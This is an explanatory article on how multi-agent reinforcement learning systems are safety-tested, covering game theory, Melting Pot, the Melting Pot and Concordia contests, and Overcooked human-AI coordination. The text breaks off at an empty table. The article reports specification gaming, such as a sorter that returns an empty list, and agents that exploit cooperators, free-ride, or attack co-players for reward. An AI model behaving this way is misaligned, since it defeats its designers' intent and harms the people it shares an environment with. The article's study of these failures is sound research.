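# Safety evaluation of multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

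## Learning agents, shared environments and what a safety test claims

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the conditions the others face. Engineers apply it to warehouse robots, board and video games, autonomous driving and automated trading. They usually test the result in simulation first, because a simulated crash does no damage and can be repeated. A test that finds no problems is harder to interpret than it would be for a single agent. An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly among co-players, which are the other agents, artificial or human, that act in the same environment. The co-players in the test may also behave very differently from those the agent meets in use.

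Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones given less weight: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The designer specifies the reward but not the behaviour, so even a single agent can earn the reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) mentions a program that had to sort a list and returned an empty one, which counts as sorted.

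### Markov games and equilibria

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it using a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. In state $s$, all agents act at once, and their actions form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. Each agent $i$ then receives its own reward $R_i(s, a, s')$, and the next step begins. Some games give every agent the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. The many remaining games are called general-sum games, and in these the agents' interests partly overlap. A common extension gives each agent only a partial observation of the state, such as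 the view from a robot's own camera.

About the smallest useful example has one state and lasts one step. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass; otherwise they crash. The first number in each cell is car A's reward, and the second is car B's.

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
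| **Car A keeps right** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given fixed policies for all its co-players. Here it is simply to do what the other car does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Writing $U_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected return under the joint policy $\pi$, the condition is

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i',$$

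where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's policies. The driving game has three equilibria: both cars keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin. The coin-tossers crash half the time, and yet neither can do better by changing alone, because against a coin toss either side of the road is equally bad. So an equilibrium can be quite unsafe. Every finite one-step game has at least one, as John Nash proved in 1950, but his theorem leaves open which one a group of learning agents will reach.

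Agents are easier to test in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium policy there guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason designers of competitive two-player agents can aim for maximum strength without considering who the opponent will be. Testers can also measure how far a policy falls short of that guarantee by its exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than against equilibrium play. In the driving game, an equilibrium policy carries no such guarantee. Always keeping left is an equilibrium policy if the other cars also keep left, but a car that follows it will crash into any car that keeps right.

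### How agents train together

To any one agent, its co-players are part of the environment. Suppose that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The probability of the next state then depends on what everybody else is likely to do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The physics, $T$, stays fixed, but $T_i$ also depends on the policies $\pi_j$ and changes when they do, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. If car B keeps left nine times in ten, car A has a one in ten chance of crashing when it keeps left. If B then learns to keep right nine times in ten, A's chance of crashing when it keeps left on the same road rises to nine in ten, so the behavior A had correctly learned is now dangerous.

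A frozen policy does not learn during a test. If all co-players are frozen, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this with the usual situation in training, where every agent is learning and the problem keeps changing. Methods with good guarantees for a single agent can lose them when other agents are also learning. For example, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, converges to an optimal policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but Hammond and colleagues note that it can cycle forever with several agents.

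In the driving game, suppose car A keeps left and car B keeps right, and after each crash both cars switch to the side that would have avoided it. Because both switch every time, they keep crashing. If each car instead switches with probability one half, they settle on the same side after two crashes on average. The road and the rewards are identical in both versions, so a test of frozen policies could not distinguish the two update rules.

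An agent's behaviour can still change after its policy is frozen. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* allows a policy to depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so the agent can adjust to a co-player within one encounter while its network stays unchanged. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers only policies that depend solely on the current state and the step number, which cannot adjust in this way. A tester needs to know whether the policy being tested depends on past observations.

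In self-play, agents learn by playing with or against copies or past versions of themselves. This is attractive because the co-players improve as fast as the learner does, and it was critical to the success of AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Manheim suspects that when an agent's model of the system is wrong, self-play reinforces the error by producing experience that seems to confirm it. For example, once a driving agent trained by self-play has settled on the left, every copy it meets also keeps left, so it never again encounters an oncoming car that keeps right during training.

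Teams of agents often train with more information than they will have during execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides methods into three types: those in which a central system controls the agents throughout, those in which each agent learns and acts separately, and those in which training is central but execution is separate. It calls the third type the most common. Many methods of this type use a critic, a learned function that estimates future reward or cost from the state and the agents' actions. A central critic may use the full state and every agent's action to guide each policy during training. Each policy uses only what its own agent can observe, so engineers can discard the critic after training.

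The critic may be less useful as a safety device than its view of the whole scene suggests. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in theory, a central critic improves cooperation no more than separate critics do, although its values may be easier to learn. The critic's estimates are also based on the co-players that took part in training. Once the engineers discard it, no part of the running system observes all the agents together.

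### A test that reports perfect safety

Suppose we train two driving agents, L1 and L2, together until they reliably pass each other on the left, and another two, R1 and R2, until they reliably pass on the right. Testers then run each pair through a thousand encounters, see no crashes, and report perfect safety.

Their report is accurate about the pairs they tested. But if all four cars share one road, there are six possible pairings, and only L1–L2 and R1–R2 are safe. The other four always crash, so a random encounter ends in a crash with probability two thirds. In a large fleet where a share $p$ keeps left, the crash probability is $2p(1-p)$, which is one half at an even split and about 2 percent when 99 cars in 100 keep left. Even then, a car that keeps right crashes in 99 percent of its own encounters.

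More testing within the same two pairs would not have helped. Albrecht and colleagues describe a way to check whether a joint policy is an equilibrium. For each agent in turn, the check holds everyone else's policy fixed, computes a best response, and tests whether it earns more than the agent's current policy. Both trained pairs pass. Each has learned a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only with co-players who share it, and only a cross-match between the pairs can expose it.

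Hammond and colleagues tested language models trained on conflicting driving conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each traffic scene in words, and the two models chose what to do. Unspecialised base models failed to leave a clear path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised models failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters chose the conflicting conventions on purpose, the models are several generations old and no reinforcement learning took place, so this result doesn't predict how often a real fleet would fail. Still, the specialised models failed together even though each had learned a rule that was correct in its own country.

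### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same objective to align their behaviour, and the driving game is a pure case. Conflict arises between agents whose objectives differ but overlap, and it covers any outcome where an available alternative would have left some agent better off and none worse off. Examples include war and several fleets emptying a shared fishing ground. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

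The classes call for different measurements. A tester can often detect miscoordination from the agents' own low rewards. Colluding agents earn high rewards while harming someone whose payoff isn't counted, so a test that records only the agents' rewards will score collusion as success. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

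This scheme excludes failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability to attack, which the same work treats as risk factors. Manheim's earlier list, which partly overlaps with this one, classifies failures by how one agent's model of the others goes wrong: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing or filtering, and goal co-option, in which an opponent takes control of the system its victim runs on.

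A stricter notion is needed for the failures that exist only in combination. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, supply one. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a specification that a system either meets or violates. A property is emergent when the verdict on the whole differs from the combined verdict on the parts:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \ne \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N).$$

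L1 and R1 each meet the specification "do not crash" when alone on the road, but together they violate it. Altmann and colleagues reproduce this problem in small grid worlds. In one, two agents must pass through a bottleneck to reach targets on opposite sides. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. It observes its own position and the nearest target, but not the other agent. The agents are trained independently and evaluated together, much as a factory might combine machines from different vendors. Altmann and colleagues report marked drops in performance and potentially safety-critical failures. A policy can hardly learn to give way to something it does not observe, and they accordingly attribute the failures to the gap between what the designer wanted from the whole system and what each agent's rewards and observations express.

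### Four claims a test may support

People who call a system "tested" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

**The claim that a failure can occur** needs only one run as evidence, such as a cross-match between L1 and R1, provided that others can reproduce it from the recorded policies and starting conditions. Testers can use any search method, however unfair, including training a co-player whose only reward is the other agent's failure, because how they found the failure doesn't affect whether it exists. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that none exists unless readers know how thorough it was.

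**A failure occurs at a certain rate under the tested conditions.** To support this claim, testers have to sample fairly and say what they sampled from. If a thousand independent encounters produce no crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The rule of thumb when there are no crashes is 3 divided by the number of runs. The 31 failures in 40 runs of the emergency-vehicle experiment are compatible with a rate from about 62 to 88 percent. These margins account only for chance, not for the choice of co-players, which moved the crash rate from zero to two thirds in the driving game.

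A thousand encounters between L1 and L2 are a large sample of one trained pair's behaviour but only one sample of the training process, which might have produced right-keeping cars on the next run. A claim about a training method therefore needs many separate training runs, with agents tested alongside partners from their own run and from other runs. A rate measured on frozen policies holds only while they stay frozen, and it also depends on the simulator. The simulation gap is the difference between a simulator and the world it represents, in physics or in how co-players behave, and more simulated runs cannot measure it. Hammond and colleagues ask for studies that compare tests with deployment directly, and they concede that a simulation faithful enough to predict what happens in deployment may be too complicated to analyse.

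**A failure stays below a bound in all conditions.** Sampling cannot establish this claim. It requires a mathematical proof, or a check of every case where there are few enough to list, as with the six pairings. The damage done by a co-player trained to be hostile shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a better-trained opponent may do more. Manheim thinks guarantees are feasible where engineers understand the system well and can write a formal model of safe behaviour. He cites an example for self-driving cars that relies on the well-understood physics of keeping vehicles apart. Constrained Markov games include a bound in the training problem by adding costs, and limits on those costs, to the model.

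A bound over all co-players may be worthless, though. In the driving game, the lowest crash rate that a car can guarantee against every possible co-player is one half, which it achieves by tossing a coin. A useful guarantee has to assume something about the other drivers, such as that they obey the local traffic law, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

**A certain mechanism produces the failure.** Evidence for this claim comes from intervention: changing the supposed cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the failure goes away. If L1 and R1 crash and someone blames poor steering, then poor steering should also cause crashes within the trained pairs, but it does not. When R1 is made to keep left, with its steering unchanged, it stops crashing with L1, which is good evidence that the clash of conventions caused the crashes. Candidate causes are harder to see in large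 neural networks, where interpretability tools can help by showing what a policy represents or why it acts as it does. Such a tool might find a signal inside R1's network that tracks which side the car is about to take, but this would only be a correlation until someone altered the signal and saw the car change sides.

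## Melting Pot: testing agents with co-players they have never met

The clash between left-keeping and right-keeping cars showed up only when cars from different training runs met. Melting Pot, a suite of simulated games from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses such meetings as its standard test. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) motivate it with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets or the majority, and the share may change from day to day. Its cars must therefore do well in a range of social situations and cope with drivers they did not train with. They must also pass a moral-sounding test, that their way of driving would still work if everyone adopted it.

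### How a test scenario works

Each game has a physical part called the substrate, which consists of the map, the objects and the rules by which they move. Formally, the substrate is a Markov game in which each player sees only part of the state. The agents under test form the focal population. The background population consists of other agents, which the designers train separately and use only for testing. A substrate and a background population together make a test scenario.

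Researchers train the focal population on the substrate for any length of time and by any method, including one with a central critic, and then freeze it. Testers put focal agents in some of the player slots and background agents in the rest, run many episodes and record the focal agents' rewards. The focal agents have trained on the substrate but never with these co-players, and because they are frozen, they can adapt to them only through memory within an episode.

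Let $c_i$ be 1 if slot $i$ holds a focal player and 0 if it holds a background player, and let $m$ be the number of focal players among the $N$ slots. The score is the focal per-capita return:

$$\bar R(f \mid \mathcal{M}, c, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\pi \mid \mathcal{M})\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the substrate and $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward. Testers draw each focal player's policy independently from the focal population $f$ and each background player's policy from the background population $g$. In the driving game, a focal population of L1 and L2 earns 0 in training. It scores −1 in a scenario with one focal car and one background car that keeps right.

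In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, which tests whether the focal population's way of cooperating holds up when a minority of players are unfamiliar. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and a focal agent often has to work out their convention by watching them. Some scenarios split the slots evenly. Universalization mode has no background players. Testers draw one focal policy and put a copy of it in every slot. A driving policy that keeps left would get a perfect universalization score, because all its copies keep left too, but it would crash as a visitor among cars that keep right.

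Clean Up, a game for seven players, allows more varied scenarios in these modes. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard. A nearby river steadily fills with pollution, and beyond a certain level the apples stop growing. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so it gives up apples while everyone else benefits. In one resident scenario, four focal agents play with three visitors that eat and never clean. In one visitor scenario, the four background agents alternate between eating and cleaning every 250 steps, starting with eating. A focal agent that responds to their eating by refusing to clean from then on will do badly. It does much better if it cleans while they eat and then returns to the orchard when they switch to cleaning.

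Independent draws also penalise a fixed division of labour. If one of seven trained agents does all the cleaning, a scenario with four focal slots leaves that agent out with probability $(6/7)^4$, or about 54 percent.

### Building the strangers

Leibo and colleagues vary the co-players from test to test, because designing a new video game each time would take a great deal of work. They use reinforcement learning to produce most of the variety, and they call these background agents bots.

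Designers choose a behaviour, such as cleaning the river, and reward the bot whenever the simulator registers the matching event. This makes learning easier for the bot than for the focal agents, which must learn from pixels and the game's own reward. For behaviour that no single reward captures, the designers train one network to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. One such bot in Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning.

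The bot must maintain its behaviour among focal agents it has not trained with. The designers therefore train bots alongside some agents likely to resemble the focal ones. In a game based on rock, paper, scissors, they trained specialists in each of the three moves together with agents that pursued the ordinary reward.

For quality control, Melting Pot runs each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and rejects any that fails to do what it was trained to do. This catches a bot that never learned the intended behavior but can miss occasional lapses. A bot that behaves as intended in all 30 episodes may still fail to do so in nearly one episode in ten.

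The method can test for an ability that no current agent has. In one version of an apple-harvesting game, each walled orchard has two entrances, so two players must trust each other to guard one entrance each and not to strip the trees. Leibo and colleagues knew that existing algorithms rarely learned this, so they penalized their bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each bot learned to guard one entrance and harvest one side. A focal agent can rely on such a bot as a partner, although the bot has learned nothing about trust.

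### Cooperators among strangers

The 2021 experiment covered 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues compared three algorithms: A3C, which was well established; V-MPO, then among the best on many single-agent tasks; and OPRE, which was designed for several agents and has a critic that uses the opponents' observations during training. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which every agent maximised its own return, and a prosocial version, in which agents shared their rewards to maximise the group's average. They left the prosocial version out of zero-sum games. They trained each algorithm once per substrate, for a billion steps per agent.

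Melting Pot scaled the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. Two reference agents helped set this scale. One chose its actions at random. The other, called the exploiter, was an A3C agent that trained directly on the test scenario, which focal agents are not allowed to do.

V-MPO had the highest average, followed by OPRE and A3C. Overall, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones, and in some games, including Stag Hunt, this could not be predicted from their training scores. In Stag Hunt, eight players collect tokens for "stag" or "hare" and then challenge each other. Two stag players earn 4 each. A hare player earns 2 regardless of its partner, and a stag player who meets a hare player earns nothing. The lower earner also drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. The raw returns per focal agent were as follows.

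| Co-players | A3C selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training group | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Seven bots that mostly play hare | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Seven bots that mostly play stag | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the prosocial agents having met only cooperators in training, so that they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. The middle row fits this account well because prosocial OPRE, the best of the four in training, earned hardly more among hare players than random play did.

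Exploitation explains the bottom row less well. Stag players take advantage of nobody, yet the prosocial agents still earned only about half to three fifths as much as the selfish ones, so something else must be lowering their scores. One possible cause is a problem that Leibo and colleagues raise elsewhere in the same work. When agents share rewards, an agent is rewarded for its partners' efforts and may learn to do little itself. Such an agent would do badly in a test that counts only its own earnings, even with cooperative partners.

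In each encounter in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns 0. Prosocial A3C agents averaged 20.0 in training, compared with 7.1 for selfish ones. But when a single focal agent joined seven unconditional cooperators, the selfish agent earned 30.9 and the prosocial one 5.7. According to the scenario's description, a rational focal agent should exploit these cooperators. Some of what looks like a failure to generalise is therefore a failure to exploit cooperators, which few people would want to train agents to do.

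In Clean Up the order was reversed. The selfish agents earned 0.0 in training under all three algorithms. Each did better in the short run by staying in the orchard, so the river filled up and the apples stopped growing for everyone. Sharing rewards gives an agent a reason to clean, because it receives part of the value of every apple its cleaning makes possible. The prosocial groups earned 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO, and only they learned to do significantly better than random play.

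The prosocial V-MPO agents still did worse with free riders, earning 28.4 each when playing with three bots that never cleaned. Part of that loss was unavoidable, since four players were cleaning for seven. The selfish agents earned 0.0 in the same scenario. Leibo and colleagues conclude that good agents will have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to their co-players.

### When every agent is the same

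Universalization tests, which fill every slot with copies of a single agent, revealed another weakness that was not apparent in training. In a chemistry game, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions running. Selfish OPRE agents earned 237.9 in training and at least 138.6 in every scenario with bots, but 1.5 among their own copies. Leibo and colleagues infer that some agents had become specialists that depended on others to do the remaining jobs. In Clean Up, the raw scores of prosocial V-MPO agents fell similarly, from 188.6 in training to 13.5 among their own copies.

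How much specialisation matters depends on how the agents are deployed. If an operator always deploys the trained group together, specialisation may be efficient and harmless. But a manufacturer that installs the best policy in every unit creates the same situation as the universalization test. The test is also easy to run because nobody has to build any bots. For the same reason, developers can easily train against it, and a good score is then no longer evidence of how the agents will behave in new situations.

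### What happens to everyone else

The focal return leaves out the background players' rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the effect on bots may indicate how agents would affect people, and they propose two secondary measures. One is the background population's own per-capita return. The other is the equality of its members' returns. If there are $m$ background players and $r_i^+$ is player $i$'s return, with negative returns set to zero, then

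$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^+}.$$

Suppose four bots earn 10 each, so that $Q = 1$. After some focal agents arrive, one bot earns 37 and the others earn 1 each. The average is still 10, but $Q$ falls to 0.325. If all four bots had dropped to 1 instead, the average would have fallen to 1 while $Q$ stayed at 1, so a tester needs both the average and $Q$. Setting negative returns to zero also hides some harm, because a bot that ends on −50 counts the same as one that ends on 0.

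Background players usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had learned too little to be useful partners. The background players' returns were generally no less equal with prosocial agents. In Chicken, where two players who both act aggressively get the worst outcome, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this was because some background players found a prosocial agent to exploit and others did not.

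On average, then, background players earned more alongside the agents with lower test scores. Anyone who chose agents by test score would often have chosen ones that left less for the other players. These comparisons leave out resident-mode scenarios, which contain too few background players for a good sample. That is a serious gap for the car manufacturer, because if its fleet succeeded, its cars would outnumber human drivers. The comparisons also only rank focal populations against one another. To say that any of them did harm, a tester would need to know what the background players earn without them.

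### What the score supports

Melting Pot is strong evidence that certain failures can occur. For example, prosocial OPRE agents thrive together but earn almost nothing among hare players, and other researchers can run the same game. The scores are averages of reward and don't measure how often agents do harm. In several games, harming a co-player is a good way to earn reward. In a game about claiming territory, a player hit by another's beam is out for the rest of the episode. One scenario in this game places a single bot that claims land very actively among eight focal agents. According to its description, the agents should often shoot the bot early so that they can divide the land in peace, and a population that does this efficiently gets a high score.

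A harm rate would be fairly easy to add. The simulator already registers an event whenever one player hits another, so testers could count hits per episode and report how often they exceed some limit. The rate would still apply only to the co-players in the suite. The designers chose these bots because each poses an instructive problem, and the suite's average weights each type, such as an altruist or a grudge-holder, by its number of scenarios. They did not sample the bots from the drivers, traders or robots that an agent will meet in use. The suite also doesn't test agents with people, as researchers did in the Overcooked cooking game, or with bots trained to find each focal agent's weakest point, as others did against superhuman Go programs. A high score therefore puts no bound on what an unfamiliar co-player could do.

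The 0-to-1 scale can also mislead. The exploiter was meant to mark the upper limit, but in some scenarios it failed to learn, either because the bots were too strong from the start or because its selfish play ruined a game that required cooperation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lists scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play, which inflates the other agents' scores. In a game called Coins, random play does so badly that every trained agent looks successful by comparison, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

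### Version 2.0 and a changed ranking

Version 2.0 more than doubled the number of substrates, to over 50, and more than tripled the number of scenarios, to over 250. It also added roles, so players in the same game can have different observations and actions, as predators and prey do. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per substrate instead of once.

The ranking of the algorithms changed in "Melting Pot 2.0". A3C, renamed ACB, rose from last to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The paper's main hypothesis is that ACB rose because it now had a component that rescales rewards of very different sizes, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. "Melting Pot 2.0" warns against treating the scores as a verdict on any algorithm.

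The results for prosocial agents also changed. They still did worse overall, with Clean Up still an exception, but they now also did best in versions of Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stag Hunt had been one of the main examples of their weakness. The scenarios, training setup and number of runs all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the shift. It is still evidence against a general rule that agents trained to share rewards do badly with unfamiliar co-players.

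Other researchers have used the games for different purposes. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate, trains and evaluates them on four substrates but omits the test scenarios, and states that social generalisation is not its subject. A result "on Melting Pot" may therefore involve no unfamiliar co-players. In *Exploring MARL Safety in meltingpot*, Parreño, Francis and colleagues (2024) removed the agents' ability to punish each other in one version of the apple-harvesting game and changed their training rewards in another. Such changes can test what sustains cooperation, which a score on the unmodified game cannot do.

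### The contests

In 2023 the suite became the basis for a public competition. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it attracted more than 600 participants. Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the territory games and a berry-planting game. The organisers gave them 22 public scenarios and held back another 51. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best baseline from version 2.0.

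The test was only partly separate from practice. For ten days, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and adjust their agents, although they could not inspect the bots. The final scores counted all 51 scenarios, including those 12.

The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they define as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both, but they ranked teams by focal return alone. The winning team submitted a hard-coded policy for each game. These policies did cope with unfamiliar bots, but the team had written them for four known games, and they would be of no use in a different one.

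Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined whether the high scorers were good at cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each entry a probability of having each ability, and a "base chance" of success in scenarios that do not require that ability. The higher-scoring entries had markedly higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

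Their evidence supports this but is not conclusive. Only 7 of the 16 labels were usable, since some coincided exactly and others were associated with higher scores instead of lower ones. For example, "teaching" and "sanctioning" always appear together in the 51 scenarios, so these data cannot separate them. The labels predicted scores poorly for several entries, which Tešić and colleagues left out of the comparison of abilities.

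A successor contest for language-model agents followed in 2024, and its proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, describes it as building on the Melting Pot contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. Participants wrote the code around a language model but did not choose the model, so a larger budget could not buy a stronger one. The contest kept the resident and visitor modes and added a round in which the five best entries played each other, so agents also faced co-players that the organisers had not designed.

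The organisers also tried to keep agents from scoring well through exploitation. They aimed for scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain, and their protocol scores the share of players who end up cooperating. A visitor that exploits seven cooperators should therefore no longer get the top score. This approach requires designers to decide in advance what counts as cooperation in each setting. Smith and colleagues found that agents were moderately successful at negotiation but seriously weak where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The results are for agents built on 2024 models, and a language model acting as game master determined what happened after each action, so an agent's success also depended on that model's rulings.

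## Overcooked: agents that work well together and badly with people

Melting Pot's unfamiliar co-players are all artificial. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents that learn only from each other can also work with people. It introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Researchers have since used this version in hundreds of studies.

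The cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Because the players share every reward, their interests never conflict, so a competent pair that scores badly has failed to coordinate. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens.

| Layout | What the players have to do |
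|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoid colliding in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Divide the work so that each does what is closest to hand |
| Coordination Ring | Travel around a narrow loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Pass items across a counter, because neither can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | Notice that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it |

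### Tests with a model of a person and with people

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with each other and kept 12 to 17 games per layout. They split the games in half and trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the action a person took in each situation. They used one model as a training partner and held back the other, the human proxy, as a test partner.

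They compared three main kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second came from a group of three agents that trained together, with altered copies of the best agent replacing the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, finished its training with the first human model.

The self-play and group-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the human proxy, they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated human play, and the human-aware agent beat them both. The proxy's poor play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the proxy scored far higher when paired with it.

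Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with only one kind of agent, for 400 steps per game. The human-aware agent scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Across all layouts, its lead over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the group-trained one (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

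The lead was smaller than in simulation. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because Carroll and colleagues later improved the agents' training settings and updated the simulation results without repeating the study with people.

### How self-play settles on a convention

In Coordination Ring, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both counterclockwise. Suppose that, early in self-play, an agent happens to go clockwise slightly more often. Its partner is a copy and does the same, so clockwise moves meet fewer obstructions and earn more reward, and training makes them more common. Eventually the agent, like the driving agent whose copies all keep left, gets no practice giving way to a cook coming the other way.

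Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents usually expected one direction for a given part of the task, while people had no such preference. The agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) shows the same clash between agents. One training run in Counter Circuit settled on clockwise movement and another on counterclockwise, and agents from the two runs struggled to play together.

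Agents can also form conventions about which equipment to use. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top.

This weakness can go unnoticed in a two-player zero-sum game, where an opponent's blunder only helps the agent, but in a shared-reward game a partner's blunder lowers the agent's own reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a branch worth 8 points because it expects its partner to play the best move, and gets 1 point when the partner does not.

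People can partly make up for an agent's rigidity. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area even when someone stood in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The human proxy could not learn during a game, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the self-play agents scored lower in simulation than with people. The higher score with people is only partly reassuring for safety, because the agent still does not yield and depends on its partner to move.

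### Joint policy correlation

Testers can measure how far agents depend on their training partners without recruiting human players. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed a measure called joint policy correlation. Testers run the same training several times, changing only the random seed, then have player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run. The average returns form a matrix, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and all other pairs off it.

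In an invented example, agents from three training runs learn to work in a ring-shaped kitchen. Those from runs A and C settle on moving clockwise, and those from run B on moving counterclockwise.

| | Player 2 from A | Player 2 from B | Player 2 from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from A** | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| **Player 1 from B** | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| **Player 1 from C** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Let $\bar D$ be the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the mean of the other entries. The average proportional loss is

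$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D} = \frac{200 - 80}{200} = 0.6.$$

On average, an agent thus loses 60 percent of its return when it plays with a partner from another run. The loss is 10 or 20 percent in the A–C pairings and 80 or 90 percent in the others, so testers should publish the whole matrix along with the average.

Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to pairs of agents that learned independently in the same small grid worlds. In laser tag, a player earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. Each entry is the sum of both players' returns, averaged over 100 episodes.

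| Game | Trained together | Cross-matched | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
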